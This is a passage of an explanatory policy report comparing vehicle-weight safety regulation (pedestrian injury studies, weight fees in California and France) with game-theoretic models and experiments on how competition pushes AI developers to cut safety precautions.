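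Weight is therefore an imperfect proxy for danger. A safety rating, such as one proposed in California, could consider other factors too. Capability is also an imperfect proxy, since two equally capable AI models may have different safeguards. The redesigned SUVs also suggest that society can reduce the harm from a powerful product without making it less powerful. In AI, one counterpart might be software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws, which would protect its users from attack however capable the attacker's model was.

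### People without a vehicle

Pedestrians cannot protect themselves by buying a heavier vehicle. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) explains that the weight of the vehicle that hits them matters little, because even a small car vastly outweighs a person. The height of its front end matters much more. A low front tends to roll a person up onto the hood, while a high front strikes the torso or head and is more likely to throw the person onto the road ahead, where the vehicle may run them over.

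Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated the effect of hood height on pedestrian injury from 202 crashes in Michigan, California, New Jersey and Texas. They measured the height of each model's hood edge from photographs and accounted for crash speed and the pedestrian's age and sex. The hood edge was 75 centimeters (30 inches) high on the typical car and 109 centimeters (43 inches) on the typical pickup. At the average crash speed of 27 miles per hour, the chance of a serious injury was 29 percent at the car's height and 60 percent at the pickup's.

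The difference grows with speed. At 15 miles per hour, the risk was 9 percent with the car and 11 percent with the pickup. At 35 miles per hour, it was 52 percent with the car and 91 percent with the pickup.

The study is small, and only 18 of the crashes involved pickups. The estimated chance of death rose from 2.7 percent at the car's height to 12 percent at the pickup's, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also left out anyone under 16, because a hood that hits an adult's waist may hit a child's head.

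Other work gives firmer evidence on deaths. Associated Press' *Vehicles with higher, vertical front ends raise risks for pedestrians* (2023) describes an earlier IIHS study, which found that pickups, SUVs and vans with hoods over 40 inches high were about 45 percent more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than vehicles with sloping hoods of 30 inches or less. The European Transport Safety Council's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026) summarizes a similar result from The New York Times, which found in June 2026 that each extra inch of hood height raised the odds of a pedestrian's death by 2.8 percent. Over the 13 inches between a typical car and a typical pickup, that compounds to about 43 percent.

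The Times estimated that 200 to 400 fewer pedestrians would die each year if vehicles had stayed about the same size over the past 25 years. That is about 10 percent of the recent rise in pedestrian deaths, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's summary of *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*, so most of the rise must have other causes. Figures in the US Government Accountability Office's *Pedestrian and Cyclist Safety* (2026) also suggest other causes. From 2010 to 2019, pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose 70 percent in crashes with SUVs, but they also rose 45 percent in crashes with cars.

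GAO's main subject was blind zones, the areas around a vehicle that the driver cannot see directly. It studied crashes at or near intersections that killed a pedestrian between 2016 and 2023. The odds that the vehicle was turning rather than going straight were more than twice as high for SUVs and vans as for cars. That would make sense if drivers of larger vehicles have more trouble seeing people at a corner. But GAO did not measure what the drivers could see, and its method cannot show how often each type of vehicle hits someone.

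Carmakers told GAO that larger vehicles need thicker pillars beside the windshield to meet federal standards for occupant safety, and thicker pillars block more of the driver's view. A rule meant to protect occupants can therefore transfer some of the risk to people on foot. One company said it used stronger materials to keep its pillars fairly narrow as its vehicles grew. GAO recommended that the Department of Transportation find a way to measure visibility, and the department agreed. It rejected a second recommendation, to then analyze the risks fully and develop responses.

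### Why the commitment did not cover pedestrians

The 2003 announcement presents the commitment as protection for vehicle occupants and does not mention pedestrians. The pressure on the companies explains much of this omission. Runge's two priorities for vehicle design were rollovers and crashes between mismatched vehicles, so carmakers could satisfy him without protecting pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths were also lower then and did not begin their long rise until around 2009.

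Carmakers may also have had a commercial reason. A company that sells both cars and pickups can tell its car buyers that they are now safer, but pedestrians are not buying its vehicles. Protecting pedestrians is probably also harder to engineer. A blocker beam fits behind the bumper, while a lower hood leaves less room for the engine and changes how a truck looks. AI developers might similarly find it easiest to agree on measures that protect their own customers, and leave out people who never use their products.

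Regulators have started to address the gap. In 2024, NHTSA proposed a hood standard to reduce pedestrian head injuries and estimated that it would save 67 lives a year. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Representative Mary Gay Scanlon of Pennsylvania had sponsored a bill to require federal standards for hood height. In September 2026, NHTSA released its first pedestrian safety ratings in *Pedestrian Safety Test Results for 2027 Vehicle Models*, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed.

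The ratings do not require anyone to build or buy a safer vehicle, but NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects them to encourage carmakers to add safer designs to more models. An ordinary crash rating can do that because buyers care about their own families' safety, but a pedestrian rating works only if buyers or carmakers care about the safety of strangers.

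## Fees on vehicle weight and California's decision against one

A fee on vehicle weight can influence even buyers who don't care about other people's safety, because it makes them pay for part of the risk they put on others. Twenty-five American states already have some form of weight-based registration fee, and France adds thousands of euros to the price of many heavy new cars. California spent more than two years studying a fee. On May 14, 2026, the California Transportation Commission adopted its *Vehicle Weight Safety Study Report to the Legislature* (2026) and advised lawmakers against one. The commission's main reasons were weak, but a weight fee does have real difficulties, and electric cars are the biggest.

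### A tax on every mile

The harm a vehicle does to others depends on how far people drive it as well as on its weight, since a pickup in a garage endangers nobody. The ideal charge is therefore a tax on each mile that rises with weight. Anderson and Auffhammer calculated one by taking the yearly cost that a vehicle imposes on other people and dividing it by 11,000 miles of driving. In cents per mile, it comes to

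1.65 + 2.1 × (thousands of pounds above 1,850).

The 1.65 cents covers deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists and is the same for every vehicle. The rest covers deaths in other cars and light trucks and rises with each pound above the weight of the lightest mass-produced car. The total fee would be 5.4 cents a mile for the average model, 3.6 cents (about $400 a year) for a 2,800-pound subcompact, and 9.3 cents (about $1,020 a year) for a 5,500-pound pickup. Duong and Scott's lower estimate for newer vehicles would cut the 2.1 cents per 1,000 pounds to about 1 cent.

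A still better tax would vary with time and place. *Vehicle Weight Safety Study Academic Report* (Raifman, Griswold and colleagues, 2026), the University of California research behind the commission's advice, points out that a heavy vehicle poses very little danger to pedestrians on a freeway.

Charging by the mile is feasible. California has run trials that measured mileage with plug-in devices, the vehicles' own data systems and photographs of odometers. The most recent used a rate of 2.8 cents a mile. Oregon, Utah and Virginia have voluntary mileage charges, and Hawaii makes owners of electric cars choose between a yearly fee and a charge per mile. But no American state varies its mileage charge by the weight of a passenger vehicle, and California's trials did not test this.

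### Gasoline as a stand-in for weight

In 2011, Anderson and Auffhammer thought it would be hard to track every vehicle's mileage, so they looked at a gasoline tax instead. Heavier vehicles burn more fuel, so their drivers would pay more per mile, and no one would have to weigh the vehicles or read their odometers. They divided their $151 billion total for yearly deaths by the 140 billion gallons that Americans burned in 2005, which gave $1.08 a gallon. Fuel taxes at the time were about 40 cents a gallon. A tax covering only the weight that vehicles had gained since 1989 would be 27 cents a gallon.

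With a fuel tax of $1.08 a gallon, the driver of a pickup that gets 15 miles per gallon pays 7.2 cents a mile, and the driver of a subcompact that gets 25 pays 4.3 cents. Anderson and Auffhammer compared this tax with the ideal tax for 8,201 combinations of model and year from 1997 to 2006. The two taxes were within 1 cent a mile of each other for 62 percent of the combinations and within 2 cents for 95 percent. The average difference was 0.69 cents a mile, or about $76 a year. A fuel tax of 96 cents a gallon would have matched the ideal tax slightly better.

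The ideal tax doesn't vary much between models, which makes a match within 2 cents less impressive than it sounds. Its standard deviation is 1.6 cents. If the values follow a bell curve, a flat tax of 5.4 cents a mile on every vehicle would also come within 2 cents of the ideal for roughly 80 percent of models, and would miss by about 1.3 cents on average. The fuel tax cuts that average error roughly in half. It charges too little for heavy cars that use little fuel, such as a diesel Mercedes sedan, and too much for light cars that use a lot, such as the Ford GT sports car.

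The gasoline tax does not match a weight fee at all for electric cars. Raifman and colleagues put the average electric vehicle in California at 4,317 pounds, 620 pounds more than the average gasoline vehicle. By Anderson and Auffhammer's formula, its driver should pay about 6.8 cents a mile, or $750 a year, but pays no gasoline tax. That gap is larger than the worst mismatch among the 8,201 older models. Gasoline use was a good proxy for weight only while nearly every vehicle ran on gasoline. A charge on AI developers based on compute could fail in the same way if they found other means of increasing capability.

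### Fuel economy rules that favored trucks

Many countries discourage fuel use with high gasoline taxes. The United States has relied more on fuel economy standards, which set a minimum average for the vehicles each carmaker sells. Since the late 1970s, the standard for light trucks has been easier to meet than the one for cars.

Suppose the standard is 28 miles per gallon for cars and 21 for light trucks (these numbers are invented). A station wagon that gets 24 lowers its maker's average for cars, so the company has to sell more small cars to make up for it. An SUV that also gets 24 raises the average for trucks, so the company can sell more large pickups. The two vehicles burn the same amount of fuel per mile, but the company has a reason to promote the SUV.

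Sedans and wagons fell from 83.5 percent of the vehicles produced for the American market in 1980 to 26.5 percent in 2022, according to the California Transportation Commission. The standards contributed to this shift, but so did gasoline prices and many buyers' preference for larger vehicles. The average new vehicle lost more than 800 pounds between 1975 and 1980, as gasoline became more expensive, and began to gain weight again after prices fell in the late 1980s.

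The standards still favored small cars over pickups, but only slightly. Anderson and Auffhammer cite an estimate by the economist Pinelopi Goldberg that the standards raised pickup prices by 0.6 percent and lowered subcompact prices by 0.5 percent, which together work like a tax of about $200 on a pickup. A fuel tax of $1.08 would cost a pickup's owner over $4,000 more than a subcompact's owner during the life of the vehicle. Anderson and Auffhammer would also have ended the separate standard for trucks, because light trucks were more dangerous to others but gave their own occupants little or no added protection.

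### Weight charges in France, Washington and elsewhere

France taxes a heavy passenger car once, when its owner first registers it. Service-Public's *Tax on the mass in running order of passenger vehicles (mass penalty)* (2026), a page on the French government's information site, gives the current rates:

| Part of the car's weight | Tax per kilogram in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Below 1,500 kg (3,300 pounds) | none |
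| 1,500 to 1,699 kg | €10 |
| 1,700 to 1,799 kg | €15 |
| 1,800 to 1,899 kg | €20 |
| 1,900 to 1,999 kg | €25 |
| 2,000 kg and above | €30 |

The tax on a 1,950-kilogram car is €6,775. It would have been €4,520 in 2025 and €1,510 in 2022, when the tax began. Disabled drivers are exempt, and families with at least three children pay less. Buyers of hybrids can subtract 100 or 200 kilograms from the car's weight. The government had planned to replace the full exemption for electric cars with a 600-kilogram deduction in July 2026. But the budget law passed in February kept all electric cars exempt for the year, according to the leasing company Alphabet's *Fiscalité et réglementation des véhicules d’entreprise en 2026* (2026), a guide for company fleets.

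Nobody seems to have measured how much the tax has changed which cars French people buy. Emme (2026), in *Malus automobile*, reports that 51 percent of the new cars registered in the first half of 2026 incurred the weight tax or a similar tax on carbon dioxide emissions, up from 48.3 percent a year earlier. The weight threshold had dropped from 1,600 to 1,500 kilograms in January, so more cars would have owed tax even if buyers had chosen the same models, and the rise therefore doesn't show that the taxes failed.

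The two taxes will probably raise over €1 billion in 2026, according to Caradisiac's *1 milliard d'euros dans les caisses de l'État* (2026). A federation of French motor businesses wants to scrap the weight tax, as the same car magazine reported in *Fiscalité automobile* (2026). In November, members of the National Assembly voted to abolish the emissions tax, but the change has little chance of taking effect, according to Caradisiac's *Les députés ont voté la suppression du malus écologique* (2026).

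American fees are mostly much smaller. Washington, D.C. has one of the highest, at $500 a year for a vehicle of 6,000 pounds or more, but owners of electric vehicles pay only $36 for the first two years. Raifman and colleagues compared what each state charged in 2024 to register the cheapest version of the Ford F-150 pickup, which weighs 4,021 pounds. The total ranged from $13.50 in Arizona to $562 in New Hampshire and averaged $110. Hawaii charges by the pound, yet its total was only $66.

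California already has a weight fee, but only for commercial vehicles, and the state counts every pickup as commercial, even one a family uses for personal trips. The owner of a 4,500-pound gasoline pickup pays $80 a year for its weight, while the owner of an SUV that weighs the same pays nothing. Raifman and colleagues found no state that charges by height.

Some cities charge more to park heavy vehicles. Paris charges visitors whose vehicles weigh more than 1,600 kilograms €18 an hour in its central districts and €12 farther out. The Montreal borough of Rosemont–La Petite-Patrie charges more for parking permits if a gasoline vehicle weighs over 1,850 kilograms, with reductions for low-income residents. Such fees may keep some large vehicles off streets full of pedestrians, but a driver with a private garage can avoid the fees.

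### How researchers estimated what buyers would do

The commission had proposed the California study in 2022, and lawmakers ordered it the next year in Assembly Bill 251. A task force of 15 organizations met five times in 2025. Its members included carmakers, car dealers, farmers, the highway patrol and groups for pedestrians, older people and the blind.

The economist David Brownstone wrote the chapter on fees in the report by Raifman and colleagues. He used a model that the California Energy Commission had built to forecast which vehicles households will own. The forecasts are based on surveys in which Californians chose among hypothetical vehicles. The model sorts vehicles into 1,425 groups by class, fuel and model year. The researchers calculated each group's fee from its average weight, added it to the purchase price and ran the forecast again. They treated a yearly fee as an extra maintenance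 cost.

They tried only two rates, both on a vehicle's weight above 3,800 pounds, which was about the average for vehicles on the road in 2024. The changes in the table are relative to a forecast for 2040 without a fee.

| | $5 a pound, once, on new vehicles | 10 cents a pound, every year, on all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee among those who pay one | $3,871 | $77 |
| Highest fee | $19,500 | $390 |
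| Average weight of all vehicles | 1.2% lower | 0.26% lower |
| Large SUVs | 17% fewer | 4% fewer |
| Heavy and standard pickups | 10.5% fewer | 3% fewer |
| Revenue in 2040 | $4.59 billion | $1.45 billion |

The 1.2 percent understates how much the purchase fee changes new buyers' choices. If nobody had changed their plans, the fee would have raised $3.98 billion in 2024. The model predicts $3.17 billion, which means people would have bought about a fifth fewer taxable pounds, partly because some would have chosen a used car or kept the one they had.

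Brownstone calls these results a lower bound because carmakers would probably respond by making lighter vehicles, which the model leaves out. But survey answers may not match what people do with their own money. The model also holds the price of a used car at a fixed share of the new price, though a fee on new cars might well make used ones more expensive.

Electric cars are the hardest problem for the fee. They are heavy, so the purchase fee would leave California with 2.3 percent fewer of them in 2040. If they were exempt, there would be 3.7 percent more, but the distribution of vehicle weights would not change, and revenue in 2040 would fall from $4.6 billion to $1.8 billion. The exemption removes the safety benefit because an electric car is as dangerous to the people it hits as a gasoline car of the same weight and shape. A separate subsidy for electric cars, paid at the same rate regardless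 of weight, would let the state encourage them while still giving buyers a reason to choose a lighter one.

### The commission's case against a fee

The commission argued that the research showed no clear causal link between heavier vehicles and the growing number of pedestrians and cyclists killed or badly hurt in California. It also argued that a fee was unlikely to change what people buy unless it roughly doubled existing vehicle sales taxes and fees, to an average of $3,871.

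Stanton Glantz (2026) objected to the causal argument in a letter nine days before the vote. He wrote two statistics textbooks and spent 34 years on a state panel that reviews estimates of the risk from air pollutants. The university researchers had written that their scope and timeline limited them to descriptive analysis. They had counted crashes and vehicles of each type but had not tried to separate the effect of weight from other factors. "The fact is that they didn't look," Glantz wrote. The commission's explanation was that weight is difficult to isolate from factors such as speeding, and the state's crash records do not give the speed at impact. Glantz suggested using whether police recorded a speeding violation instead. This would be a rough measure, but he is right that a study that never tested for an effect is not evidence that there isn't one.

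The commission's argument was about pedestrians and cyclists, so it also left out most of the people whom weight endangers. The strongest evidence is about people in other vehicles. The commission's report cites some of that research, and Michael Anderson, who helped produce that research, also co-wrote the university report. A better argument about pedestrians would have been that a weight fee protects them only indirectly, because a vehicle's front-end height affects their safety more than its weight does.

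The $3,871 is the average fee among buyers who would pay one in Brownstone's only purchase-fee scenario, not a threshold. He did not test a smaller purchase fee, but his yearly fee is a partial test of one. Over 15 years it adds up to $1.50 a pound, or 30 percent of the purchase fee. It produces 29 percent of the purchase fee's effect on pickups, 24 percent of its effect on large SUVs and 22 percent of its effect on average weight. So the response looks roughly proportional to the size of the fee, though buyers perhaps react slightly less to later costs. Li estimates that a smaller charge, a purchase tax of $2,444, would also have reduced sales of light trucks.

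The commission's reasoning was stronger on road wear, which some people see as another reason to charge for weight. Commercial trucks cause nearly all the wear, because damage to pavement rises with the fourth power of the load on each axle. A heavy pickup or electric car may put 5,000 pounds on an axle, a quarter of California's legal limit. Since a quarter to the fourth power is 1/256, that axle does about 0.4 percent of the damage of one at the limit.

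Instead of a fee, the commission suggested a voluntary safety rating that would cover people outside a vehicle as well as those inside. A state has few other ways to influence vehicle design, because federal law prevents it from setting its own safety standards. The commission would have preferred a federal rating, and four months later NHTSA released its first pedestrian ratings. California could still go further by rating the danger to people in other cars. But a rating costs the buyer of a dangerous vehicle nothing, and under a voluntary program a carmaker could decline to have its worst models rated.

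### Changing the choice or paying for the harm

The commission treated a fee as ineffective if it doesn't change which vehicles people buy, but lawmakers had asked about more than purchases. In California's *Government Code section 14527.3*, they told the task force to study the costs and benefits of a fee "to offset unreasonable impacts". A fee can make people pay for the risk they put on others even if they all buy the vehicles they would have bought anyway.

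A corrective charge is supposed to equal the harm, however many purchases it changes. Suppose a pickup does $2,000 more harm to others than a sedan over its life, and a builder values the pickup at $10,000 more than the sedan after allowing for the difference in price. Society as a whole is better off if the builder buys the pickup, and a $2,000 charge doesn't change that decision. Someone who values the pickup at only $500 more will switch to the sedan. If few people switch, most pickup owners may value their pickups highly, or they may not have noticed the fee, which is more likely with a small yearly charge than with one on the sales contract.

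The right size for the charge therefore depends on the harm, and neither of Brownstone's rates was based on an estimate of it. An extra pound costs other people about $3.50 over 15 years (roughly $5 in 2024 prices) by Anderson and Auffhammer's numbers, and about $1.70 by Duong and Scott's. The purchase fee of $5 a pound is at the top of this range. The yearly fee of 10 cents a pound comes to $100 per 1,000 pounds, close to the $113 a year that follows from Duong and Scott's study. So the fee that the commission thought too small to matter may be about right for weight above 3,800 pounds, at least if the newer crash data are a good guide. France's top rate, €13.60 a pound, is far more than crash deaths alone would justify at American levels of risk.

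Under Anderson and Auffhammer's fuel tax, a pickup owner would pay at least $4,000 more than a subcompact owner. For example, over 150,000 miles, a pickup that gets 15 miles per gallon burns 4,000 more gallons than a subcompact that gets 25, and the tax on those gallons is $4,320. The $3,871 fee is also close to this difference, but mostly by coincidence, because it is an average over everyone who owes California's purchase fee, from buyers of slightly heavy sedans to buyers of giant electric pickups. The fee would be $8,500 for a 5,500-pound pickup and zero for a light subcompact, a gap about twice as large as the one from the fuel tax, or about one and a half times as large after adjusting for inflation.

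Drivers would pay the fuel tax a few dollars at a time and could reduce it by driving less, whereas the purchase fee is due all at once and is the same whether someone drives 3,000 or 20,000 miles a year. Still, a difference of several thousand dollars between vehicles isn't excessive in itself, since Anderson and Auffhammer arrived at a difference that large by adding up deaths.

Whether making drivers pay for the harm helps the people harmed depends on how the state spends the money. Brownstone thinks spending it on safer roads or enforcement would matter more than the reduction in vehicle weight. The commission estimates that California is $215.7 billion short of what its transportation system needs over the next ten years, including paths and crossings for pedestrians and cyclists. The purchase fee would cover roughly 15 to 20 percent of that shortfall.

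The commission advised lawmakers who still want a fee to collect it every year with the registration, which keeps administrative costs down, and to adjust it so that it doesn't discourage electric cars. A low yearly fee affects buyers' choices less than the purchase fee did in Brownstone's model, where exempting electric cars eliminated the effect on weight. A fee designed this way would mostly raise money. Raising money is a reasonable aim, but the commission had rejected a fee partly because it would not change behavior.

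### Low-income and rural owners

A per-pound fee takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. The purchase fee would burden poor households less than this suggests, because only buyers of new vehicles would pay it, and the vehicles that incur it cost $55,600 on average. It could also affect poorer households later by raising used-car prices. A yearly fee on every vehicle would immediately affect people who drive old pickups because they were cheap. The state could avoid this by charging the yearly fee only for model years from 2024 on. First-year revenue would then be $78 million instead of $850 million, but by 2040 it would reach $1.2 billion, compared with $1.45 billion from a fee on all vehicles.

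Poorer Californians also have more to gain from safer streets. The commission found about 50 percent more pedestrian deaths and serious injuries per person in disadvantaged areas than elsewhere. A fee could therefore help poor neighborhoods overall if the state spent the money on crossings and lighting there. Without a rule requiring this, richer towns might get more of the improvements, because local taxes pay for much of this work.

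Pickups are 50 percent more common in rural counties than in urban ones, and many farmers and builders cannot do their work with a small car. Rural owners also drive past fewer pedestrians, although a heavy pickup on a country road is still dangerous to people in other cars. Unlike a flat fee, a mileage tax that varied by place could reflect this difference. A fuel tax might be worse for rural drivers than a purchase fee, because many have to drive long distances. But California's existing fee applies to pickups and not SUVs, so a single fee for all passenger vehicles would at least treat a rancher's pickup like a heavy SUV in Los Angeles.

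The obvious answer is to exempt some owners, though Raifman and colleagues note that discounts by income or occupation require people to prove they qualify, which makes work for them and for the state. The commission suggested using a vehicle's value as a rough guide to its owner's income. An exemption for farmers or builders would also excuse some of the heaviest vehicles on the road, and the fee would then give their owners no reason to choose lighter ones.

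A rebate would avoid that problem. Anderson and Auffhammer note that a government could return all the revenue to drivers. If California divided the $850 million from the yearly fee equally among its 29.4 million light vehicles, owners would get back about $29 per vehicle. Anyone whose vehicle weighed less than about 4,090 pounds would get back more than they paid, and the owner of a heavier one would still save 10 cents a year for each pound they cut by switching to a lighter vehicle. Money returned to drivers could not also pay for crossings and lighting to protect pedestrians, so lawmakers would have to choose between the two uses or split the revenue.

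## What models and experiments say about AI races

Researchers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the police reports on car crashes, so they study AI races with mathematical models and with experiments in which people play games for money. A model can show how competition might push companies into risks they would all rather avoid, but not how likely this is, because researchers choose the assumptions and some of their models give conflicting results.

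### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, c, and then chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

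A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The stronger team has a lead of Δ, the difference between the two capabilities. If it chooses safety s, its rival can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. By cutting just far enough, the rival wins and expects a payoff of almost s − Δ. By letting the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). So the rival cuts its precautions to win only if

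s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and its rival expects 0.2. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win and both would be better off, with payoffs of 1 and 0.5. But the rival could then win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader would have to cut its own precautions to stay ahead, and the two would end up back at 0.4 and 0.2. The two drivers who both buy heavy cars are in a similar trap.

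When enmity is below 1, the model also has more dangerous outcomes that neither team would leave on its own. A losing team is no worse off for dropping its precautions, so the trailing team could drop all of them and force the leader to lower its safety to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues leave these outcomes out, which seems reasonable because a team with no precautions would do worse by winning than by losing.

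For companies, enmity can be mostly about money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies a similar model to companies and suggests two reasons a company might prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Coming first may bring little advantage, or a disaster may damage the wider economy the company depends on. A windfall clause is a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. It would make winning worth less, so it should reduce the danger much as lower enmity would.

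### How knowledge of rivals changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when the teams know less about one another. In the simplest case, no team knows even its own capability. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and n teams all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by the same amount. Each extra win is worth s × e, the gap between its own success and another team's. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs slightly more risk. The gain and the loss balance when s × e = 1/n, so s = 1/(e × n), again with a maximum of 1.

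Their formulas for all three cases give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes larger risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to do the same. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that can see it is ahead by at least 0.5 takes every precaution, but a leader that can't see its rival's capability skips some precautions in case the rival is close.

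More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and winning depends much more on capability than on precautions. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, if capabilities run from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest favoring lines of research in which cutting corners gains little time. They also suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge. Secrecy might lower the risk in some cases, but they note that it would make trust harder to build.

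### Racing for something not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. A company that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but it has less left for preventing a catastrophe. In Armstrong's model, a successful AI is always good for the team that builds it. In this one, companies might race even if they expect winning to leave them worse off than if no one built AGI.

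Dividing the same total resources among more companies makes the race faster and makes AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Each added competitor gives companies another reason to hurry, so they shift money from safety to speed.

Above a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but companies keep racing. Dziuda explained in an article from her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

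In a much simpler example with invented numbers, two companies can each race to build AGI or stay out. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either builds AGI, there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 200. Otherwise, the winner gains 100 and the other company gains nothing. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

| A company's own expected payoff | The other stays out | The other races |
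|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 0 | −80 |
| It races | −20 | −50 |

If one company races, the other loses 80 by staying out but only 50 by joining in. Both may race and lose 50 each, though neither would lose anything if both stayed out. Unlike the two drivers, who were each better off with a heavy car whatever the other bought, each company would stay out if it were sure that the other would too. An agreement between them would need trust and a way to check on each other, but perhaps no penalty.

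### When the proposed policies help

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that four kinds of policy can help in some circumstances: consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public project.

Consolidation, in which companies merge or leave the race, counteracts the effect of dividing resources among more competitors. But it also reduces competition, and Dziuda acknowledged that competition often benefits consumers.

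Limits on resources such as compute always delay the arrival of AGI, but their effect on safety depends on the number of companies. Above the critical market size, extra resources make the eventual AGI more dangerous, so a limit helps. Below it, a limit can increase the risk, because companies with more resources would put enough of them into safety to make AGI less dangerous. A charge that made compute more expensive might have the same problem. Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

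A commitment device, such as a contract with penalties, makes a promise hard to break. If a company can use one to convince its rivals that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, the rivals should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off, according to UChicago Harris. Industry-wide rules could also relieve the pressure to move fast, so Bueno de Mesquita thinks companies may have selfish reasons to ask for regulation.

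Armstrong's model gives some support to this argument. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader makes a binding promise to take every precaution, the rival can win with a safety of almost 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to about 20 percent. The leader loses the race but still expects a payoff of about 0.4, the same as before. With enmity of 1, however, its payoff would fall from 0.2 to zero, so it wouldn't make the promise.

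A government could also start its own AGI project and put safety ahead of speed. Private companies might then race less hard, as they would if a rival had promised to slow down. But the project would add another competitor, so it would probably have to be much more cautious than the private companies to make the race safer overall.

### Whether a bigger danger stops the race

Models differ on whether companies would slow down if the danger were greater. Tan argues that they wouldn't, and cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who found that greater danger might even make things worse, because people who think a catastrophe is more likely become more impatient and invest less in preventing one. But in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarizes, two companies race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high.

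The invented example suggests how both could be right. Suppose a catastrophe costs each company 2,000 instead of 200. If the other company races, joining in still improves a company's expected payoff by 30, because the chance of catastrophe is the same either way. But if the other company stays out, the expected payoff from racing alone falls from −20 to −740. The size of the danger therefore affects a company's decision only if it thinks its rival might stay out.

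Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made the race safer. The results may differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so information only helps them decide how many precautions to drop. Companies that move step by step can slow down as long as their rivals do, but they need to see what those rivals are doing.

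Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing companies with companies that try to maximize their joint profit. If being first is a big advantage, competitors may release AI too early, especially if their systems use similar technology. But a company may also wait for a rival to test the market so that it can learn from the rival's experience. If every company does this, too few release anything.

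### People in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race. Of the 471 people recruited online between June 2024 and July 2025, 340 finished. Each person ran an imaginary technology company and competed with one other participant.

A race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average is nine. In every round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves a player one and a half. The players also earn points in each round:

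| A player's own points | The other chooses safe | The other chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players tie, each gets 50. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who chose unsafely in half the rounds would face a 30 percent chance in the 60 percent group. The loser can't suffer a setback and keeps the points from each round.

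The next table gives the average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Average points over a whole race | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player, if both are safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each player, if both are unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| An unsafe player against a safe one | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| A safe player against an unsafe one | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10 percent, a player who must choose one option for the whole race does best by being unsafe, whatever the other does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by matching the other. Two safe players do far better than two unsafe ones, but a player who expects an unsafe rival earns more by being unsafe too (27 points instead of 5 at 60 percent, and 7 instead of 5 at 90 percent).

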